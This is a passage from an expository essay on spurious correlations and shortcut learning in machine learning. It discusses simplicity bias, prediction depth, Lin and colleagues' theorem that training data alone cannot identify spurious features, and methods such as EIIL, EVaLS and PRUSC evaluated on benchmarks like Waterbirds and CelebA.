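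The relevance version works better in such cases. A radiologist can say that the task is to find disease in the lungs and rule out the metal token for that reason, without claiming to know every pattern in the lungs that matters.

People also create spurious cues when they write the data, as SNLI's caption writers did with "sleeping". They would surely have agreed that the word does not mean "contradiction", but each was writing a few captions and none was looking at the whole collection. Comparing datasets may not expose such cues. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that one earlier method relies on the cue being missing from at least one other dataset, which is rarely the case if the writers of both followed the same instructions.

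Annotators can supply knowledge of the intended task, which the labels only partly record. Their judgment also indirectly forecasts which features will stay reliable, since what makes something a hummingbird is the same everywhere, while its surroundings vary. But an annotator can know that a feeder is not part of a hummingbird without knowing how often feeders will appear without birds in the model's inputs. In a garden that hummingbirds visit constantly, the feeder might remain a good cue for years, but predicting that would require knowledge of the garden.

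## The view that harm depends on what a model learns easily

A feeder can mislead a hummingbird classifier only if the classifier has learned to use it. The views discussed so far judge a cue by its relation to the label, the test domain or the task, regardless of the model. Murali and colleagues argue that harm also depends on how easily the model learns the cue. Their example is a network that learns to tell even digits from odd ones. In one training set, every even digit appears with a composite number and every odd digit with a prime. In another, every odd digit appears with a white patch. If neither pattern holds in the test domain, both cues are spurious on the test-domain view. But recognising primes is much harder than the task, so the network doesn't learn to use the numbers. It does learn to use the patch, and fails when the patch is gone.

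### Harmful and benign cues

To their definition of a spurious feature, Murali and colleagues add a definition of a *harmful* one. Let Ψ stand for how difficult a model *M* finds it to predict the label *y* from the input *X* under the training distribution. A spurious feature *s* is harmful for that model if

$$\Psi_M^{P_{tr}}(X,y)<\Psi_M^{P_{tr}}(X,y\mid \mathrm{do}(s))$$

The term do(*s*) means intervening on the training data so that the cue no longer correlates with the label. If this makes the task harder, the cue counts as harmful, because it had been making the task easier. Otherwise, it counts as benign.

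They mostly measure difficulty by prediction depth, which Robert Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021. A deep network processes an image in a series of layers. At each layer, one finds the training images that the network represents most similarly to that image (29 of them in this study) and notes their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which that label stays the same through the last layer. A low depth means that the network needed little processing to settle on a label.

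To test whether easy cues do the harm, Murali and colleagues stacked pairs of small images, with the cue on top and the core feature below. A handwritten 0 or 1, for example, might sit above a picture of a coat or a dress. Both halves matched the label in every training example. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and then blanked out the top half:

| Cue (mean prediction depth) | Core feature (mean prediction depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
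| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Photographs of aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Photographs of aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters, one of the two with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

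Guessing would score 50%. With both halves visible, every model scored about 99% or more, so an i.i.d. test could not have distinguished them. The last row averages four runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. The cue and the core feature were about equally hard to learn in that setting, and which one a network learned depended on its random starting point.

How hard a feature is to learn also depends on the model's design. Murali and colleagues describe a training set in which even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits have one in the bottom right. A fully connected network learns the position of the patch and does badly when the patch moves at random. A design called Deep Sets cuts the image into pieces, processes each separately and combines the results without regard to where the pieces came from. It can't use the patch's position, so the cue is benign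 for it, as position was for the convolutional network trained on stars and moons.

The paired images are a special case because the core feature was enough to get every label right, so a harder cue could not help a network that had learned that feature. In the earlier pictures, where shape was right 75% of the time and colour 85%, breaking the link between colour and label would lower the best possible score. The formula should therefore count colour as harmful even for a model that learns shape more easily. Being harder to learn than the core feature makes a cue benign only if the cue can add little to what the core feature already predicts.

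Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had drawn a similar distinction between "malignant" and "benign" bias. They call a bias malignant if a model trained on the biased data does worse on a balanced test than a model trained on balanced data. To apply either definition, someone must first single out a cue, because breaking a correlation requires knowing which one it is.

### Why the easier cue usually dominates

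Researchers call a network's preference for easy rules simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Harshay Shah and colleagues paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either image alone was enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the digit, so replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks, ensembles and special training methods made no difference. The 2026 paper reports that networks can learn to use the photograph if one singles out the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis. The bias therefore comes from the usual ways of training, not from a fixed limit on what networks can learn.

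A cue that is sometimes wrong has to be stronger to dominate. In the simplified model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network at first learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the two features and α is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. A cue that agrees 95% of the time has to be more than 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. One that agrees 75% of the time has to be more than twice as strong.

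In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that an easy cue can keep a network from learning the intended rule at all. Under an XOR ("exclusive or") rule, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts the label. Eisenstein's miniature language contains such a rule when its four phrases are equally common, and the word "pizza" would be an easy cue alongside it. In the proof, the easy cue is a third input that agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples.

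They study a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps, using a random batch of examples for each. Early in training, the network's responses to the cue and to the XOR rule both grow exponentially, but the response to the cue has a large head start. Once the network can use the cue to classify most examples correctly and with confidence, those examples barely change it any more, and its response to the XOR rule almost stops growing. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that fit the cue and to 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue.

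The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When λ stays constant, simulations suggest that the network can learn XOR later, in separate units, without forgetting the cue. In an idealised calculation for one unit, the response to XOR grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 if one example in ten is an exception and 0.09 if one in a hundred is. A few exceptions can therefore lead the model to learn the intended rule, but it takes longer when there are fewer of them.

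The cue can also keep its influence after training ends. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The paper splits the output into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. In a linear network whose data fall into clusters, the patterns that match the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. If most waterbirds appear over water, the background shapes the largest clusters.

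They also work out how much weight each pattern has in the final output. If the clusters' centres lie at right angles to each other, the weight for a cluster with share π of the data is, apart from its sign,

$$|w|=\frac{\pi\lVert\mu\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

where ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from the origin and σ̄² is the average scatter within clusters. Take a distance of 1, a cluster with 45% of the data that fits the shortcut and one with 5% that breaks it. With a scatter of 0.1, their weights are 0.82 and 0.33. With a scatter of 0.001, both are close to 1. So in this model a shortcut stays dominant because the examples within each cluster vary. Lim and colleagues conclude that a popular explanation, that training pushes examples as far as possible from the boundary between classes, can't be the whole story, since the imbalance remains when a penalty prevents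 this.

More data sometimes stops a model from relying on a simple spurious cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest message that conveys all the training labels. The message states a rule and then corrects its errors, so a more complex rule shortens the message only if it saves enough corrections. For example, a perfect but complex rule might take 1,000 bits more to state than a colour cue. If colour is right 85% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.61 bits per example, and the complex rule gives the shorter message after roughly 1,640 examples. If colour is right 99% of the time, that takes about 12,400 examples. If colour is always right, it has no errors to correct, so the colour cue gives the shorter message however much data there is. Marty and colleagues found that neural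 networks switched features in the same order as ideal compressors on a partly synthetic benchmark.

### Measuring one feature against another

If a cue's effect depends on what else the model could learn, it makes sense to define shortcuts by comparison. In their game-theoretic account, Li and colleagues compare two features on pairs of examples that agree on one and differ on the other. For each kind of pair, they take how often the model gives both examples the same answer and subtract how often the true labels match:

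$$S_k(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)}-\delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)}\,\big|\,(X_i,X_j)\in\Omega_k\big]$$

Here δ is 1 if its two subscripts are equal and 0 otherwise, and Ωₖ contains the pairs that differ on feature *k* but agree on the other feature. The feature with the lower score is a shortcut relative to the other. Suppose a model sorts coloured digits by colour when it should sort them by shape. On pairs that differ only in colour, it gives different answers although the labels match, so colour scores −1. On pairs that differ only in shape, it gives the same answer although the labels differ, so shape scores +1. The shortcut bias is half the gap between the two scores, so here it is 1, the maximum.

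Applying the definition requires knowing *Y*, the true label of every example, including those in which colour and shape conflict. The training data may contain no such examples. The definition is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model that is right on some examples but not all has a shortcut relative to that feature. Presumably this is because a model's own answers can count as a feature, in which case any error becomes a shortcut.

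Li and colleagues model training as a game in which each example reinforces either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. In this model, training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the shortcut dominates even with random batches, but they assumed large batches and almost no exceptions. Unlike Li and colleagues, they also did not assume that part of the network already detects the core feature.

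The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into adjustments, also affects which features a model relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one lit pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different place for each digit. SGD tends to learn features one at a time, strongest first, while a newer optimiser called Muon learns them together. On test images where the pixel's position did not match the digit, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When the pixel was made brighter, the network trained with Muon did better, because the pixel became the stronger feature and SGD concentrated on it. Simplicity bias therefore protects a model when the intended feature is the stronger one.

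Exploratory experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, have rated many features on one scale. Suppose that every training passage is either Spanish code or English prose, so that language and the presence of code predict the label equally well. After further training on these labels, the model sorted Spanish prose and English code by language. The experimenters ran such contests for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, and gave each feature a strength *s* such that

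$$\text{average log-odds of following A over B}\approx s_A-s_B$$

The difference in strength between two features predicts which one wins, much as the difference in chess ratings predicts the result of a match. It correctly predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs that the experimenters had not used to fit the strengths. Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, and whether a passage contained false claims was among the weakest.

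These strengths depend on more than the text. Applying a simple classifier to the model's internal activations, without changing the model itself, gave a somewhat different ranking of the features. When two features were nearly tied, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which was stronger. Describing the intended feature in the prompt, which supplies side information in words, usually moved the model towards that feature.

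### Does easy mean spurious?

If the harmful cues are the ones a model learns first, a developer could perhaps find them by watching the model train, without any side information. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, give the best argument for distrusting easily learned cues. Brains took millions of years to evolve the ability to recognise objects, and engineers have worked on the problem for decades, so a trivial solution is unlikely to exist. A very simple rule that seems to work therefore probably relies on something peculiar to the training data. They limit the argument to hard problems and accept the usual preference for simple solutions elsewhere.

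Dagaev and colleagues propose using a weak model to detect shortcuts. When each class of handwritten digit had its own colour, a model with no hidden layers scored 97.0% and a large network scored 99.9%. The small gap suggests a shortcut, and the large network trained on coloured digits scored only 38.4% on plain ones. However, when they trained and tested both models on plain digits, the weak model scored 90.8% and the large network 99.6%. Plain digits are an easy task, so a developer would have to know what score to expect before treating a high score from the weak model as a warning.

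The weak model can also guide the training of a large one. Dagaev and colleagues weighted each training image by the probability that the weak model would misclassify it, so images that were easy for the weak model counted for little. They tried this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after adding a coloured line or faint noise to 30% of the images in each class. With the coloured line, these weights distinguished altered images from unaltered ones with 91.5% accuracy. Weights from a large network were 70.0% accurate, no better than labelling every image unaltered. When trained with the weak model's weights, the large network performed about equally well whether the added cue was helpful, absent or misleading.

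Using a similar idea, Nam and colleagues train one network to rely heavily on whatever it learns early, and a second to concentrate on the examples that are difficult for the first. On a coloured-digit dataset where colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training examples, this raised accuracy on a balanced test from 35.3% to 63.4%. A method that used labels for the colours reached 59.7%. So if the easy feature is the wrong one, a developer can do well without labelling it in each example.

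But the easy feature is sometimes the right one. Nam and colleagues also corrupted photographs, for example by blurring them or adding noise, and linked each kind of corruption to one kind of object. On a balanced test, an ordinarily trained network scored 22.7% when the task was to name the object and 98.3% when it was to name the corruption. The same reversal occurred with the coloured digits when colour was the intended feature. In such cases, a method that treats whatever the network learns first as spurious would steer it away from the feature the developer wants. Nam and colleagues describe their assumption as "a cheaper, yet generic form of human knowledge", which is fair, because someone has to judge that the intended feature is harder to learn.

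Dagaev and colleagues' own results showed a milder form of the problem. Their method helped less with classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the weak model had learned something about the objects themselves. They know of no simple procedure that guarantees a suitable weak model, and they say the choice depends partly on one's beliefs about the world.

Murali and colleagues make the more cautious claim that low prediction depths early in training should "raise suspicion". They trained a network on photographs in which 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. Many images had a prediction depth of one layer, and accuracy was only 59.9% when the backgrounds were swapped. Training on balanced backgrounds moved the depths towards later layers and raised that accuracy to 80.2%. In all their experiments, the warning was visible in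 the prediction depths within two passes through the training data, but not in the accuracy curves.

A low depth doesn't show what the network has found, so Murali and colleagues then looked at heatmaps of the early layers. They found the low depths suspicious in X-ray models of pneumonia and Covid-19 because these diagnoses are hard even for people. The heatmaps for these models highlighted areas outside the lungs, which they judged irrelevant because both diseases mainly affect the lungs. Lim and colleagues also inspected their networks' predictions by hand to work out which shortcut each network had learned.

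In a network trained to detect collapsed lungs, some early layers focused on chest tubes. To find out whether this did harm, Murali and colleagues needed still more knowledge, because the dataset didn't record which patients had a tube. They worked with radiologists to list the terms for such tubes, searched the written reports of another X-ray collection for those terms, and trained a separate network to find tubes in the original images. The first network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed-lung patients with a tube and 0.74 for those without, each measured against the same healthy patients.

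## Why training data alone cannot identify spurious features

Murali and colleagues had to look beyond the labelled images to find out whether the chest tubes did harm. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no analysis of labelled data alone can, in general, identify spurious features if "spurious" means that a feature doesn't cause the label. Their argument starts with four probabilities.

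### Two processes, one table

Suppose each picture shows a handwritten digit in red or green. The digit's shape suggests one of two labels, and so does its colour. Both labels are equally common, and the cues agree with them this often:

| Shape | Colour | Share of training pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 0.6375 |
| right | wrong | 0.1125 |
| wrong | right | 0.2125 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.0375 |

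Across all the rows, shape agrees with the label in 75% of the pictures and colour in 85%, as in the earlier example. Half of the pictures come from one environment (a source, such as a particular hospital) and half from another, but the dataset doesn't record which environment each picture came from.

Lin and colleagues describe two processes that could have produced this table. In the first process, shape causes the label. A coin flip picks the shape, and the label then matches the shape 75% of the time in both environments. The label in turn determines the colour, which matches it 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. Shape is therefore the invariant feature, because its relation to the label stays the same across environments, and colour is spurious.

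The second process swaps the roles, making colour invariant and shape spurious. A coin flip picks the colour, and the label matches the colour 85% of the time in both environments. The shape then matches the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of each kind of picture:

| Shape, colour | Shape causes label: environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average | Colour causes label: environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
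| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right, right | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.600 | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.680 | 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| right, wrong | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.150 | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.120 | 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| wrong, right | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.200 | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.2125 | 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.170 | 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255 | 0.2125 |
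| wrong, wrong | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.050 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The two processes have different environments but identical averages, and a developer with the pooled pictures sees only the averages. Anything the developer computes from the pictures, such as a correlation, a network's error rate or the list of pictures the network gets wrong, therefore has the same probability distribution under both processes. An i.i.d. test set doesn't help, because it comes from the same pool.

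A third process would produce the same table. Suppose a coin flip picks the label, and shape and colour then each depend only on the label, matching it 75% and 85% of the time respectively. Neither feature causes the label here, just as the signs of disease on an X-ray don't cause the disease.

Colour is the stronger predictor under all three processes, so the strength of its correlation with the label can't show whether it is spurious. Real datasets show no simple relationship between predictive strength and spuriousness either. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how much information groups of features in several datasets carried about the label, and a substantial fraction of the most informative groups were mainly spurious. For predicting a film's genre, features of appearance and surroundings carried more information than several of the core features. In a dataset of emotional expressions, core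 and spurious features carried similar amounts.

### The theorem and its proof

The same problem arises with any distribution. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features, $X_s$ the spurious ones and $Y$ the label, and let $P(X,Y)$ be the distribution of inputs and labels after pooling the environments. Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues states that one can always find other features $X_v'$ and $X_s'$, in the invariant and spurious roles, such that

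$$X_v'\neq X_v,\qquad X_v'\cap X_s\neq\varnothing,\qquad P(X',Y')=P(X,Y)$$

Here $X'$ and $Y'$ are the inputs and labels that the new process generates. In words, some other process would produce exactly the same data, and at least one feature that is spurious under the original process is invariant under the new one.

The proof works by swapping features. Take the simplest case, with one invariant and one spurious feature. Probability theory allows us to break up a joint distribution in any order, so we can begin with the spurious feature:

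$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)$$

The right-hand side can be read as a recipe. First draw a value for the old spurious feature, then a label that depends on it, then a value for the old invariant feature that depends on both. To turn the recipe into a causal process, Lin and colleagues add two independent random numbers, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

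$$X_v'=X_s,\qquad Y'=F^{-1}_{Y\mid X_s}(\eta_1),\qquad X_s'=F^{-1}_{X_v\mid Y,X_s}(\eta_2)$$

Each $F^{-1}$ is an inverse cumulative distribution function, and it converts a uniform random number into a value with the required probabilities. In the digit example, the second step uses the colour to set the label, flipping it for 15% of the range of $\eta_1$. The old spurious feature now causes the label, and the data look the same as before. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them with the spurious features.

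The appendix constructs a process for the pooled data but doesn't divide the data into environments. The digit example shows how to divide it, by letting the new spurious feature's link to the label vary across environments around the required average.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The learner sees only inputs and labels, with no record of which environment each example came from.
- The invariant features are the label's direct causes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no single definition of an invariant feature, and choose this one because the label's relation to its direct causes survives any intervention that leaves the label itself alone.
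- Any mechanism is possible. The learner can't dismiss a process because it would be a strange way for pictures to get their labels.

Dropping any of these may let the learner tell the features apart. Lin and colleagues drop the first by adding information such as when or where each example arose. The third is the one people most often drop without noticing. Nearly everyone who looks at a red 7 assumes that the shape makes it a 7, because they already know about digits.

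### More pictures of the same kind

The theorem concerns the distribution itself, which a developer would know after collecting infinitely many examples. The estimate of 0.6375 has a standard error of about half a percentage point with 10,000 pictures and about a twentieth of a point with a million. But both processes give 0.6375, so a more precise estimate doesn't help distinguish them.

This is consistent with the finding of Marty and colleagues that more data can lead a model to abandon a simple cue. More data can show which rule predicts best on the training distribution. In the digit example, that rule uses colour, and more data from the same distribution can't show the developer whether to trust it elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities don't disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude, and conclude that "data cannot replace making assumptions".

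Even recording which environment each example came from doesn't help if the environments are too similar. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a linear model in which the invariant features determine the label, apart from random noise, and the label then shifts the spurious features. They prove that if this shift is the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant features. For example, if ten hospitals all use the same metal token in the same way, we can learn no more about the token from all ten than from one.

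### Coloured digits with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues also tested existing methods in this situation. They used the standard dataset of coloured digits, which follows the first process, and built a second that follows the other, with colour as the intended feature. In the test domain, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The two training distributions were the same except for the environments, which most of the methods didn't see.

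| | Test accuracy when shape is intended | Test accuracy when colour is intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule that follows shape (expected) | 75% | 10% |
| Rule that follows colour (expected) | 10% | 85% |
| ERM (ordinary training) | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| *Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues) | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |

ERM mostly followed colour on both datasets, which worked very badly on the first and was nearly right on the second. EIIL mostly followed shape, so it did well on the first and badly on the second. Each method's training accuracy was similar on the two datasets (86.4% and 86.3% for ERM), so the developer would have had no warning of either failure. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the environments, unlike the other two, scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

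A compromise between shape and colour wouldn't solve the problem. Given the probabilities above, any rule based on these two cues scores at most about 55% on whichever test it does worse on. To reach even that score, the rule has to give the opposite of the answer both cues indicate whenever they agree.

EIIL, short for environment inference for invariant learning, is the most instructive case because it was designed to manage without recorded environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) introduced it in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. It has three steps:

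1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training examples into two artificial environments, so that the relation between the reference model's features and the label differs between them as much as possible.
3. Train a new model to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in both.

If the reference model predicts from colour, the second step puts pictures whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second. Shape is right 75% of the time in both, so the new model uses shape rather than colour.

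If the reference model had relied on shape, the same procedure would have divided the pictures by whether shape agrees with the label, making shape look unstable and colour look reliable. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that a method free to divide examples using both inputs and labels can make an invariant feature appear to vary.

Creager and colleagues acknowledge that EIIL depends on its reference model, and that the ideal division requires knowing the spurious feature in advance or having a model that extracts it. They tested this dependence on the standard coloured digits by varying how often the label disagreed with the shape. When it disagreed more than 20% of the time, ordinary training relied on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as a method given the original environments. When it disagreed less than 10% of the time, shape was the better predictor, so ordinary training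 relied on shape and did well, while EIIL treated shape as the feature to avoid and failed. EIIL did well throughout with a reference model built by hand to follow colour, but using such a model amounts to specifying the spurious feature in advance.

### Grue emeralds and free lunches

The same evidence can support incompatible predictions. Nelson Goodman illustrated this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue. Goodman's solution relied on our habits rather than on any fact about emeralds, because we have long used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue".

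The stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues are close to Goodman's case, since shape and position agree on every training picture. In the coloured digits, shape and colour conflict in 32.5% of the pictures, so the data show how often each is right, but not which relation will last. Recording which environment each picture came from can separate the two digit processes, provided that the invariant relation stays the same in every environment. Goodman's puzzle applies to that kind of assumption too, because one can define a grue-like relation that holds in every environment so far and changes in the next.

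The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, favour no learning method over another because they average errors over every possible labelling of the inputs outside the training set. They don't apply to the digit example, where shape and colour form only four combinations and the training data contain all of them many times. The difficulty there is that the right answer for a familiar combination may change. Critics of the theorems often object that the world is more orderly than this, so the average includes mostly problems that nobody will meet. That objection doesn't apply to the digit example, which compares just two orderly processes and takes no average.

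In all three cases, a learner needs an assumption that the data don't supply. The result of Lin and colleagues is narrower than the other two but more useful to a developer, because it shows that the learner needs to know what causes the label.

### Methods that succeed without group labels

Several methods seem to do what the theorem rules out. Researchers usually test these methods on datasets with group labels, which record the suspected spurious feature for each example, and report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, 95% of the waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The worst group is often waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the usual task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of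 the training images.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents EVaLS, a method that uses no group labels at any stage. EVaLS starts with an ordinarily trained network and computes its loss, a measure of error, on held-out examples. It takes equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples from each class, then retrains the network's last layer on them. To decide how many examples to take, it divides other held-out data into environments with EIIL and picks the number that gives the best performance in the worst environment.

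*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduces PRUSC, which sorts the training images into clusters by how an ordinarily trained network represents them. It then removes about half of the network's connections, chosen so that the network represents images of the same class more similarly across clusters and images in the same cluster less similarly. Finally, it trains the remaining network a little more on a class-balanced selection of images.

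The table compares their worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training and of a method that retrains the last layer with group labels:

| | Ordinary training | Without group labels | With group labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVaLS on Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| EVaLS on CelebA | 47.4% | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| EVaLS on UrbanCars | 18.7% | 82.1% | 79.6% |
| PRUSC on Waterbirds | 74.9% | 82.5% | 91.5% |
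| PRUSC on CelebA | 49.7% | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| PRUSC on ISIC (skin cancer) | 34.4% | 75.1% | 77.7% |

These are large improvements, and in two rows the method without group labels scored higher. Ghaznavi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for UrbanCars. The dataset contains a second spurious feature that the group labels don't cover, so a method that relies on the labels corrects only for the first. In the skin-cancer images, coloured patches appear on the skin in nearly half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones. Le and colleagues added patches to malignant images for testing, and PRUSC classified 75.1% of these correctly without having trained on any.

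But each method makes an assumption about which features are spurious. EVaLS assumes that the examples with high losses come mostly from the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. That is true if the network has learned to rely on the spurious feature. On the coloured digits, EVaLS would find high losses where colour disagrees with the label, and its selection of examples would weaken the network's reliance on colour. This would help if shape were the intended feature and do harm if colour were, but the losses would be the same in both cases. Ghaznavi and colleagues describe their work as consistent with the result of Lin and colleagues, because they don't claim to identify spurious features and only try to correct whatever shortcut a trained model has taken.

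PRUSC assumes that the clusters reflect spurious features. To support this, Le and colleagues grouped CelebA images into eight clusters and checked what the images in each had in common. On average, 97.3% of the images in a cluster shared its most common gender, and 97.0% shared its most common hair colour. The difference is in the expected direction but small. In another dataset, the clusters might reflect something useful, such as the species of waterbird, and the method would then train the network to ignore it.

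Such assumptions look safer in Waterbirds than they are. The label always matches the bird but matches the background only 95% of the time, so a search for a perfect rule would select the bird. Yet the same photographs could have come from a process in which the background determined the label, with occasional errors, and the label then determined which bird to paste in. We reject that process because we know how people label birds.

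The benchmark also accidentally provides some side information. Le and colleagues point out that in the benchmark's validation set, the data used to choose settings, each kind of bird appears equally often over land and water. Retraining the last layer on a class-balanced selection from the training set gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.5%, but an earlier study that took the selection from the validation set reported 92.6%. EVaLS also retrains on held-out validation data, so this balance may have improved its result on Waterbirds.

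Other methods use group labels more openly, to choose their settings. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) notes that methods which look for warning signs early in training need a stopping point, which researchers usually choose using group-labelled validation data. The paper's method avoids this choice by slightly altering each image after training has finished and recording whether the predicted label changes. This method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels. The method still assumes that this sensitivity distinguishes examples that fit the spurious rule from those that don't.

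Inferred groups can also be wrong. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several correction methods with group labels from an automatic procedure called SpRAy. The methods usually worked less well with these labels than with the true ones. The study also warns that SpRAy may pick up features that correlate with the label only by chance when groups differ greatly in size.

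Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, try to state the missing assumption. They study graphs, networks of points and links that can represent molecules, in which one part determines the label and another is spurious. They first prove a similar impossibility result. Suppose the invariant part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in every environment, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in another. The two parts then look equally reliable in the pooled data, so that data can't show which one is invariant.

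To exclude such cases, they assume that the two parts are never equally informative about the label in any environment. They write that this also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but the assumption as stated does not, because both of the counterexample's processes satisfy it. When shape causes the label, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 80% or 90%, depending on the environment. When colour causes the label, colour agrees with it 85% of the time and shape 80% or 70%. The method chooses between the two processes only in its next step, when it trains an assistant model and uses that model's mistakes as a guide to the spurious part. As with EIIL, this works only if the assistant has learned the spurious feature.

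The success of all these methods is good evidence that ordinary training often learns the spurious feature first, at least on the benchmarks researchers use. A developer may reasonably guess that the same will happen on a new dataset. But researchers chose many of these benchmarks because ordinary training fails on them, so they are a poor guide to how often that guess would be right.

### Is there anything to identify?

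The claim that training data can't reveal which features are spurious is easily confused with the claim that there is no fact about which features are spurious until someone names a test domain. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, just as they can believe that a coin under a cup shows either heads or tails without knowing which.

The positions in this debate combine the claims differently:

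| A feature is spurious if ... | Can training data alone reveal it? | Is there a fact before anyone names a test domain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| it fails in the test domain | no, unless the test domain matches the training distribution | no |
| it does not cause the label | not in general | yes |
| it is a single word that predicts the label | yes, by counting, if one assumes that words should be uninformative | yes, for tasks that require understanding language |
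| people judge that it should not count | no, because labels record only part of what people intend | yes, once someone has settled what the task is |

The view that harm depends on ease of learning doesn't fit neatly into the table. Murali and colleagues define spurious features by the test domain, which commits them to the second claim. Dagaev and colleagues hope to detect shortcuts with a weak model, but their method relies on a prior belief about how hard the task is.

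The theorem of Lin and colleagues supports only the first claim, that training data cannot identify which features are spurious. It presupposes that the second claim, that spuriousness depends on the observer, is false, because each of the two digit processes has a definite feature that causes the label. The developer can't tell which process produced the pictures. Citing the theorem as support for the second claim therefore misreads it. Bell and Wang offer a better argument for that claim, which is that no correlation holds under every distribution.

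The theorem is also more surprising on the causal view than on the test-domain view. If "spurious" means "fails in the test domain", it is unsurprising that training data can't show which features are spurious, because the training distribution doesn't constrain the test domain. On the causal view, whether a feature is spurious depends on the process that generated the training data, and one might have expected that process to leave some trace in the inputs and labels.

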